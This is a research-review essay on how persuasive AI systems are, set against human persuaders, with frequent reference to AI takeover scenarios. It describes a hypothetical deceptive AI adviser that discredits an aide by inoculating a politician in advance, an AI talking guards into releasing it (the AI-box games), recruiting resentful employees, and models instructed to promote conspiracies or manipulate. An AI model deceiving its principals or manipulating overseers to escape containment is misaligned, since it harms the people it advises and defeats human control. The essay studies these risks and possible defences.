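By 2021 Nyhan himself regarded backfire effects as "extremely rare in practice". He argues that false beliefs last because corrections seldom reach the people who need them, and their effects fade when they do. After Barack Obama published his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Politicians and friendly media also keep repeating the false claims.

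The same could happen in the trusted-adviser scenario. Even if the dismissed aide proved that the AI had lied, the effect of that proof might fade while the AI kept repeating its story.

### Persuasion in parallel

Coppock (2021) draws on many such experiments in *Persuasion in Parallel* to argue that people with opposed views respond to the same persuasive information by moving in the same direction and by about the same small amount. A newspaper article or a video typically shifts opinions by about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. After ten days, between a third and a half of the effect remains.

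Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) tested the effect of an article by the Republican senator Rand Paul, who wanted to replace America's income tax with a flat rate. The participants were 860 people from an online labour market and 518 policy professionals, including political staff, lawyers and journalists. On a seven-point scale, the article raised support for a flat tax by 1.13 points among Republicans in the online group and 0.54 among Democrats. Among the professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats, though the Democrats' shift could be due to chance. Ten days later, the professionals' shift had faded by more than half, whereas the online Republicans kept about 80% of theirs. Professional knowledge may therefore give officials some protection against a single article, but not complete protection.

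One party moved twice as far as the other, so "parallel" overstates how similar their shifts were. More importantly, neither party moved away from the article's position.

People can be moved by an argument while disliking it or the person making it. An earlier draft of Coppock's book illustrates how this could happen with an imaginary Thanksgiving dinner, where a conservative uncle argues for a wall on the Mexican border. His progressive relative becomes slightly more opposed to the wall and furious with the uncle, whose rating falls from 90 to 8 out of 100. But the relative's support for other border security spending rises from 20 to 25, because some of the uncle's points about security were new. A researcher who asked only whether the uncle had been convincing would miss this increase.

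Groups can keep moving in the same direction without coming much closer together. Take an invented example in which supporters of a policy think there is an 80% chance that it works, and opponents think there is a 20% chance. Both read a study whose result is 1.3 times as likely if the policy works as if it doesn't. A rational reader multiplies the odds by 1.3:

- Supporters start with odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. These rise to 5.2, which is a probability of about 84%.
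- Opponents start with odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. These rise to 0.325, which is a probability of about 25%.

Each group has moved by four or five points, and the gap between them has shrunk only from 60 points to 59. Someone who looked only at the gap could easily conclude that nobody had changed their mind.

### When trust differs

Rational people can also move apart after hearing the same message, if they disagree about what it is evidence for. Suppose two officials both think there is a 50% chance that a system is safe, and an inspector declares it safe. The first official believes that the inspector passes 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. The declaration multiplies this official's odds that the system is safe by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the probability to 80%. The second official believes that the inspector takes bribes from firms with something to hide, and so passes 60% of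 unsafe systems but only 40% of safe ones. The declaration multiplies this official's odds by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, which lowers the probability to 40%.

Both officials have reasoned correctly from the same report, and their probabilities are now 40 points apart. If the second official had merely distrusted the inspector and treated the reports as worthless, that official's probability would have stayed at 50%. People move away from a message only if they take it as evidence that the opposite is true.

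Political opinions can move in opposite directions when people learn which side supports a policy. When Americans hear that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republicans usually become more favourable to it and Democrats become less favourable. Coppock calls such information a group cue and excludes it from his hypothesis.

Five political scientists discussed the book in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), and much of the criticism concerned that exclusion. John Sides asked how often persuasive messages reach people without a group cue attached. He also pointed out that survey experiments make people read things they might otherwise ignore, and that on many issues American opinion has moved apart in practice. Andrew Little replied that opinion could have moved apart because partisans see different information. Jamie Druckman noted that an absence of backlash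 doesn't disprove motivated reasoning, which can also affect what people choose to read. Little suggested that motivated reasoning might explain why the two sides fail to converge.

Critics of takeover scenarios can't assume that people will hold their views more strongly when an AI argues against them. A guard who regards everything the AI says as a trick might do so, for the same reason as the second official. Critics have much better support for their claim that a single message changes people's views only a little, and that much of the change soon disappears.

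But it is hard to work out from this what months of messages would do. Suppose each message moves someone by 5 points and half of the effect is left after ten days. If a new message arrives every ten days, the total approaches

5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 points,

and never exceeds it. With one message a day and the same rate of decay, the total would approach about 75 points. That can't be right as a general rule, since the Fox News viewers who watched CNN for four weeks barely changed their views. Later messages must usually add less than the first, perhaps because they repeat it or because people stop paying attention. These laboratory experiments are too brief to show how quickly the returns would diminish for a trusted adviser with something new to say each day.

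### Preparing people to resist

Psychologists have also tried to make people harder to persuade. In the early 1960s William McGuire proposed a method similar to vaccination, called inoculation, in which people who first read a weak version of an argument with a rebuttal should better resist a strong version later. McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested it on beliefs that people had rarely heard anyone question, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. On a 15-point scale, agreement averaged about 12.6 among people who read no attack on the belief, 6.6 among those who read an attack without preparation, and 10.3 among those who were inoculated first. Reading only arguments in favour of the belief beforehand gave much less protection.

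Few beliefs are as undefended as that one, and inoculation usually has a smaller effect. In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains combined the results of dozens of inoculation experiments and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations compared with no preparation, enough to move someone in the middle of a group past about 17% of its members. That is still several times the effect of a typical persuasive message in Coppock's experiments, although the two kinds of study measure different things.

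Inoculation wears off too. In a 2021 paper, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues studied an online game in which players learn disinformation techniques by using them. Players whom the researchers tested regularly were still better at spotting misleading headlines three months later. Without regular tests, the benefit faded within about two months.

Forewarning means telling people that someone is about to try to persuade them. This gives them time to think of objections and generally makes them harder to persuade. But when Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn reviewed the research in 2003, they found that people sometimes shift towards the expected message before hearing it, particularly on subjects that matter little to them. One explanation is that people would rather seem to have held the view already than seem gullible.

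An AI company could use both methods to train staff who guard a confined system, and would need to repeat the training every few weeks. But most inoculation experiments test people against a fixed message or a familiar trick. An AI in conversation could drop an argument that a guard had practised resisting and try another.

A deceptive AI adviser could also use inoculation. Before the politician met the dismissed aide, the AI could describe the aide's likely defence and rebut it. When the aide then told the truth, it would sound to the politician like the excuse the AI had warned of.

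## Controlled experiments with AI persuaders

Studies that use leaflets and fixed articles can't show what happens when a persuader answers each objection as it comes up. Language models have made this much easier to study, because researchers can run thousands of live conversations and assign people to them at random.

The first results supported the critics of takeover scenarios. In 2023 Huang and Wang pooled earlier studies and found AI systems no more persuasive than humans on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and also found no significant overall difference. One test for publication bias, which arises when dull results stay unpublished, suggested that the small studies had unusually large effects. Another, which estimates how many results are missing, found none missing. The researchers attributed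 the discrepancy to the small number of studies and the large differences between them. With so few studies, neither test provides strong evidence about publication bias. Newer experiments have found AI clearly more persuasive than humans.

### AI against trained humans

The most thorough comparison is by Hackenburg and colleagues, who collected 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. Besides the elite debaters, their AI systems competed with a random sample of the British public, the best of 1,154 people from a four-round online persuasion tournament, and canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuader in each group could win £1,000, except in the random sample, where the top tenth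 got £10 each.

| Human persuaders | Number | Humans' average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Even AI's smallest lead, over the debaters, is very unlikely to be due to chance, with an interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points. AI was ahead on all ten policies the researchers used.

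Among people who initially opposed the position, the AI also persuaded more to support it: 48%, compared with 24–34% for different groups of humans. This result is less dramatic than it sounds, since a shift of only a few points can take someone from mild opposition to mild support.

An average could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each person's ability. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments scored higher than the AI. The best, a debater, scored 9.9 points, compared with the AI's 13.9. These individual scores are rough because most people held fewer than 30 conversations, and the method pulls uncertain scores towards the group's average, which could make a rare talent look ordinary. But even without that adjustment, fewer people appeared to beat the AI than would be expected by chance.

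These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's general argument that human persuaders are close to the limit, because the debaters achieved only about two-thirds of the AI's effect. However, the setting favored the AI. Everyone had to type, whereas canvassers usually rely on their voice and manner, and nobody could paste in prepared answers or start writing while waiting for a reply.

### Speed and the number of claims

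Hackenburg and colleagues then invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, to help them catch up with the AI. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

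Shortening the AI's messages and slowing it down worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the same length and pace, it tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The researchers think the AI's lead comes from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. Each extra claim might persuade people a little. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

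This evidence is partly correlational, since slowing the AI changed more than the number of claims. But if the explanation is right, adding claims has diminishing returns. The researchers' model is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points. To gain another 4 points this way, the AI would need to make about 114 claims in a conversation of roughly 15 minutes, and few people would take in that many.

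People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). This fits poorly with Mercier's view that people check claims against what they already know. However, most people know little about the details of British policy, and these participants had no time to look anything up and little reason to care.

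Laboratories that want to protect staff from a confined AI could limit the length and speed of its messages. That would remove its persuasive advantage over humans, but the slowed AI in the experiment still moved people by roughly 10 points.

### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

Takeover scenarios depend a great deal on whether AI automatically becomes more persuasive as it becomes more capable. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and estimated how much each change added to persuasiveness.

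| Change to the AI | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 possible replies, freely downloadable models | 2.3 |
| The same method, mainly commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
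| Giving the AI information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a separate model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to pick replies. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9. With this method, the small model matched or beat a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Persuasive AI is therefore unlikely to stay limited to a few companies. Its spread gives fraudsters better tools but also makes people more likely to hear from rival AIs.

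Model size mattered less than many people had feared. On the fitted trend, a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the leading models of early 2025 would be only about 3.2 points more persuasive. By comparison, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The newer version moved people by 11.8 points, and the mixture of older and newer systems in the 2026 contest with humans moved them by about 13. These experiments used different issues, so they are only loosely comparable, but the results show no sign of a sudden jump. The trend was fitted to chatbots, so it is weak evidence about a system that finds a wholly new way to persuade.

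Mercier thought AI might gain most from tailoring its arguments to each person, but early experiments were discouraging. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages using details about each reader, and these did no better than generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, got much the same result and found that interactive conversation didn't clearly help either. But in the debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, personal information did seem to give the AI an edge over humans.

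*The Levers of Political Persuasion*, which used much larger samples, suggests that personal information helps, but by less than one point whichever method the AI uses. Conversation makes a bigger difference, as talking with an AI was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. This partly supports Mercier's example of Peter Singer answering each reader in person, since a conversation lets the AI respond to a person's actual objections even if it knows nothing else about them.

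These results are evidence against Kastner's story of nudges aimed at demographic groups. They are weaker evidence against a scenario in which an AI adviser has read a politician's email for a year, because the AIs in these experiments had only a person's opinion, a short explanation of it, and at most nine facts about the person, such as age and party.

Instructions borrowed from psychology often failed. Telling the AI to use deep canvassing, the method that reduced prejudice in door-to-door conversations in South Florida, made it less persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Asking for facts and evidence worked best, but it made some models' claims much less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time under this instruction, compared with 78% under others.

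Lying doesn't seem to be what persuades people, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A persuader that makes more claims may start making false ones because it runs out of true ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining all the most effective choices would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. These effects are large for a chat of about ten minutes, but they fall far short of an ability to persuade anyone of anything.

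### Voters in four elections

AI is much less persuasive about famous politicians. Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that the conversations moved support by two or three points on a 100-point scale. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, while Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump.

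David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than a campaign advertisement's. The advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved candidates' ratings by a little over 1% of the scale's range. A conversation therefore has about twice the effect of an advertisement, or slightly more, but takes several minutes of a voter's attention.

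Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland before the 2025 elections and found an average shift of about ten points. The shift was larger among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. This resembles the results of field experiments, where persuasion works best on choices that voters know less about. The AI was also more persuasive when it discussed policies than the candidate's personality.

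Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. So knowing about an attempt at persuasion doesn't make people immune to it, although these participants had no particular reason to think the AI was dangerous. The researchers told the AI to stick to the facts, but it still made inaccurate claims, and it made more of them when it supported right-leaning candidates.

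### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because believers have a reputation for being impossible to persuade. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about a fifth on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The AI could draw on decades of published evidence for theories such as those about the moon landings.

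Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried the same thing when there was hardly any evidence. They recruited 472 believers within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking with the AI reduced belief by about seven points more than a chat about something else did. It also reduced belief more than reading a list of the known facts did.

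In the Trump conversations, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and recommending patience. An AI can evidently persuade people without giving them many facts. Some of the change carried over to a second gunman's threat against Trump two months later, when people who had talked with the AI were less likely to think that the truth would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about a later church shooting.

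This evidence isn't reassuring, because AI can also persuade people of false things. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it, though the difference could be due to chance. An ordinary GPT-4o did about as well in both directions.

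People rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more than it did among people who had heard the truth. About a quarter of the relevant claims the misleading AI made were false. But even in the most accurate quarter of its conversations, belief rose by more than ten points, so an AI can evidently mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them.

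An important limit of the experiment is that participants started near the middle of the scale, already half willing to believe the theory. Large changes were also more common toward the truth. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

The false beliefs were also fragile. After the researchers told people that the AI had misled them and a second conversation corrected its claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This suggests that a competing source can undo a great deal of persuasion. But this correction came within minutes, answered every false claim, and was accompanied by the researchers' admission of the deception. The dismissed aide in the trusted-adviser scenario would have none of these advantages.

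Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and left it almost as effective at arguing against them. When newer models were instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points. Training a model to resist such instructions protects people from a human who wants to misuse it. That training would protect them from a misaligned AI only if it had made the AI honest, and in a takeover scenario that kind of training has gone wrong.

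### How quickly the effects fade

Most of the change in political opinions disappears within weeks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after the same period.

In their 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people to rate the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. About 5% of the humans' effect remained, which was too small to detect.

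The loss must slow down over time. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, the share left after ten months would be

0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001, or about 0.01%.

The actual share is more than a thousand times larger. The exact share is uncertain because these figures come from different experiments and the interval for the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3. But a small part of the change from one short conversation seems to last for most of a year.

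This result also suggests that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, because an effect produced that way probably wouldn't have lasted for months. The AI's influence also didn't fade faster than the humans' did, as it might have if its long messages had merely overwhelmed people before they could think of objections.

Beliefs about conspiracy theories seem to last longer than opinions about policy, perhaps because people keep hearing arguments about immigration or taxes from all sides, while few hear anyone argue with them about the moon landings. If so, an AI's influence would last longest on subjects that nobody else discusses with its target, such as whether a little-known colleague can be trusted.

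### From opinions to actions

People don't always act on a changed belief. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to share it. When an AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of it fell by about 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, belief rose sharply, but the share willing to post in favour of it rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance.

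People may be more careful about what they say in public because spreading nonsense harms their reputation. This fits Mercier's view that people can hold strange beliefs without acting on them. But nobody published the posts, so the experiment measured what people said they would do.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured real behaviour by having an AI try to persuade British participants to sign one of eight genuine petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. These effects are at least as large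 as many that other researchers have found for face-to-face canvassing.

The AIs that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, though 15 is too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Filling a conversation with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points when the AI could mix all the strategies.

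The two effects also involved different people. The AI mostly changed the opinions of those who didn't yet support a petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already supported it but needed prompting to sign.

This makes some takeover scenarios more plausible than others. An AI that wants an accomplice might do better to look for someone who already resents their employer than to convert a loyal guard. Most people with such feelings never act on them, so an AI that is good at getting people to act could matter more than one that is good at arguing. But signing a petition takes a minute and is legal, so we can't infer from petition signing how many resentful employees would commit a crime.

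### Who moves, and when

A modest average effect can hide very large shifts in some people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5 instead of only at the end. In a group of 84 people, 44 hardly moved, ending only about 4 points closer to the AI's side on a 100-point scale. The other 40 moved a long way early on, drifted part of the way back, and ended about 44 points closer. The statistical method sorts people into groups whether or not sharp divisions exist, so the split may be less clean than these figures suggest, but some people did shift a lot.

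Costello and colleagues looked for traits that predict such differences. They compared how far an AI could raise belief in a conspiracy theory with how far it could lower it. The gap was 39 points in the most easily moved quarter of people and 17.5 in the least easily moved quarter. People moved more if they trusted AI and less if they used it often. Political views, age and religiosity made no clear difference. An official with a trusted AI adviser would both trust AI and use it often, so the findings don't show whether that official would be easier or harder to persuade than most people.

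People with strong opinions may be harder to persuade. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the single open conversation about universal basic income had, if anything, less effect on people who started with firm views, although this result depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people, some of whom read a short warning before an AI tried to persuade them. The warning reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 48% (interval 37% to 60%). A guard at an AI laboratory would presumably have far more training. But about half of the effect remained, so a laboratory that relied on warnings alone would be taking a risk.

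Most of these experiments make persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary life. Researchers pay people to hold a conversation they might never have chosen, and nobody interrupts to argue the other side. Payment doesn't fully explain why people stay engaged, since participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* could stop after two exchanges without losing money, yet stayed for seven on average. But they had volunteered for a study. Outside a study, differences in how many people see a message usually matter more than differences in how persuasive it is.

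In other ways the experiments may underestimate AI. The participants were talking to a stranger, usually only once about each subject. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people often receive persuasive messages from friends or doctors, and that an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than someone the listener already trusts. By the same reasoning, an AI that the listener has come to trust may be more persuasive than one they have just met. Trials lasting weeks can test this better than a single chat.

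### Acting against self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest is harder to test than their general view of persuasion, because the test needs participants who have something to lose. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closest to such a test. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, paid them £140 an hour, and offered prizes to the best. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, explained what particular donations would achieve.

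The AI raised 14.7 pence more than the canvassers out of a £1 bonus (interval 11.3 to 18.1). It persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. An AI clearly outperformed trained humans at getting people to give away money, which is the kind of result that shouldn't happen if the prediction is correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor could still reasonably object. They had already criticized experiments in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, and the sum here was only £1. The participants had only just received the money, and many were probably glad to help children. Giving a few pence to a cause they liked cost them something, but it is odd to say they acted against their own interests.

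The test was small compared with the firm's own fundraising record. AppcoUK raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. The donors gave their own money, and the canvassers worked in their usual way instead of typing. We don't know how many people turned them down, so we can't say whether an AI would have done better, but many people would notice spending £36.50.

Other measures also give little support to the idea that AI can persuade people to make real sacrifices. In experiments on political action by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could raise extra money for an organisation by clicking up to 100 times. Talking with the AI led to only 2.3 more clicks on average, and the effect was no longer clear when the researchers excluded one petition about child poverty. People could also donate part of a bonus. The AI raised donations by 8 pence across all bonus sizes,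 and by 12 pence when the bonus was £2 to £4. Neither test included trained human persuaders, so the results don't directly show whether AI would be more persuasive than they are.

The evidence therefore weakens the prediction but doesn't refute it. AI's lead doesn't disappear as soon as real money is involved, but no experiment has yet shown people giving up something they would miss. A fairer test would compare AI with experienced fundraisers or salespeople, let each side work in its preferred way, and have them ask people for a week's wages of their own money. Researchers would check a month later whether the people who gave regretted it. No ethics committee is likely to approve the version most relevant to a takeover, in which the AI tries to get someone to betray an employer.

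## Role-plays, capability tests and real incidents

In March 2002 Yudkowsky acted out the resistant-guard scenario. He played a confined AI in a private text chat, and a volunteer who expected to refuse to let him out played the guard, or gatekeeper. They agreed to talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky promised to pay $10 if the gatekeeper still hadn't let him out. The gatekeeper let him out, and so did a second volunteer that July, when the stake was $20.

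He then wrote rules for anyone who wanted to repeat the game. The AI player may lie, or make threats within the story, but can't offer real money or threaten real harm. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, without consulting anyone, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Only a deliberate release counts, so the game goes on if the AI player tricks the gatekeeper into typing the words, or into accepting a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The AI player also decides how any test within the story turns out, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one.

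Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree. Yudkowsky set this rule because he thinks people who read a winning argument would tell themselves it wouldn't have worked on them. He is probably right, but the secrecy also stops anyone from judging whether the argument would work on a guard who believed the danger was real.

Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, won one, lost two and stopped. Even with randomly chosen gatekeepers and a different persuader in each game, three wins in five games overall would be compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky was the persuader in every game, and the gatekeepers cared enough about AI to volunteer. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

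Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and argued that escaping is much easier than most people assume. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another game in which the AI was let out. The AI player in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* lost a lot of time working out the details of imaginary nanobots. Their release wouldn't have counted as a win, though a real AI whose guards released its nanobots might not need anyone to open the box.

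Players have published several transcripts, but participants in one online discussion couldn't recall any in which the gatekeeper lost. Gatekeepers are probably less embarrassed to publish games they won, so the published games probably make the AI players look worse than they are. The announced results may have the opposite bias, since a surprising win by the AI player makes a better story. Yudkowsky recommended announcing each game in advance, which would at least let outsiders count the AI players' losses.

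Critics object that the gatekeepers knew they were chatting with a person and that nothing terrible would happen if they gave in. Prisons are a more realistic comparison. Prisoners of ordinary intelligence badly want to get out and their guards are far from perfect, yet they rarely talk their way out. Defenders reply that any wins by the AI players are significant, because the players weren't superintelligent and couldn't use bribes or hacking.

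Prisoners sometimes recruit staff. In 2015 a worker at a prison in New York State smuggled tools to two murderers she had got to know over many months, and they cut their way out. Police killed one and caught the other within about three weeks. Guards might not be able to recapture an AI that had copied itself elsewhere.

The games are reasonable evidence against the claim that a person determined to refuse can never be persuaded in an evening. We can learn little from them about how often it would happen when the person stands to lose more than $20 and some pride. Yudkowsky also suggested versions in which the AI had to persuade a committee, or in which gatekeepers could report secret conversations to each other. Those would be closer to how a careful laboratory would guard an AI, but he said he didn't have time to run them.

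### Tests with simulated and paid targets

AI developers and governments need tests they can repeat for each new model. These tests measure both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds.

The cheapest tests use a second chatbot as the target. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts how often models try to persuade a simulated person when instructed to. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases where the topic was plainly harmful. The later models GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried in such cases, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse than earlier Gemini models. These tests show whether a model will obey a malicious user, but not whether it would persuade a real person.

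Researchers can also measure success with simulated targets, but the results are not very convincing. In tests that OpenAI reported in February 2025, its GPT-4.5 model tried to persuade another chatbot to donate imaginary money. It succeeded more often than OpenAI's other released models, partly by asking for only two or three dollars out of a hundred. The tactic might work on people too, but the chatbot that gave the money away had no use for it and had been trained to be helpful.

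Google DeepMind uses both simulated and human targets in its tests. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), researchers paid 610 people in Britain to take part in a study. Some talked with a model that had instructions to win them over and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Others read cards with common arguments about the same topic. On most measures, the model changed more opinions and actions than the cards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but wasn't significantly more successful.

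Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, extended this method to nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro. The model had a hidden goal, and in half of the conversations it also had instructions to manipulate. A third group read one-sided cards instead. Everyone could then act on their opinion with money the researchers had promised them.

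| Subject | What people could do with the money | AI compared with cards: opinions | AI compared with cards: money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Donate some of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group | More change | No clear difference |
| Investment | Stake a further bonus ($1 in the US) on their investment plan | More change | More people staked money |
| Health | Give up some of a bonus for a trial of the supplement | Mixed | No clear difference |

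When money was involved, the AI therefore did better than the cards only if people hoped to make a profit. They believed that their stake might double, stay the same or halve, so they were betting the money rather than giving it up. However, the cards also argued for one side, so an AI that does no better than them may still have some effect.

The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies about public policy when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal. But the instructions usually made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers can't infer how well manipulation works from how often a model attempts it.

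Appeals to fear or guilt may even have backfired, as people were less likely to move towards the AI's position if it had used them. They were more likely to do so if the AI had made them doubt their surroundings or had disparaged other people. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for having tested many of them. But the second pattern is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on an AI adviser, because in the trusted-adviser scenario the AI works by making a politician distrust a colleague.

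Governments have also been involved in this research. Several researchers behind *The Levers of Political Persuasion* worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven critical risks to assess.

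Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism that participants have little to lose applies to nearly all of these tests, so even large samples provide little evidence about dangerous acts. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of their study, King (2026) warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

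The criticism matters less for helpers who don't know they are doing anything dangerous. A test in which agreeing seems to have no bad consequences is a reasonable model of a contractor accepting an ordinary-looking job, but a bad model of an engineer who would go to prison for helping.

### What the companies' safety rules cover

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four risk categories in its rules, the Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It graded the risk in each category from low to critical.

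OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers. The company now gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. It said it would address persuasion through its instructions for model behavior, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

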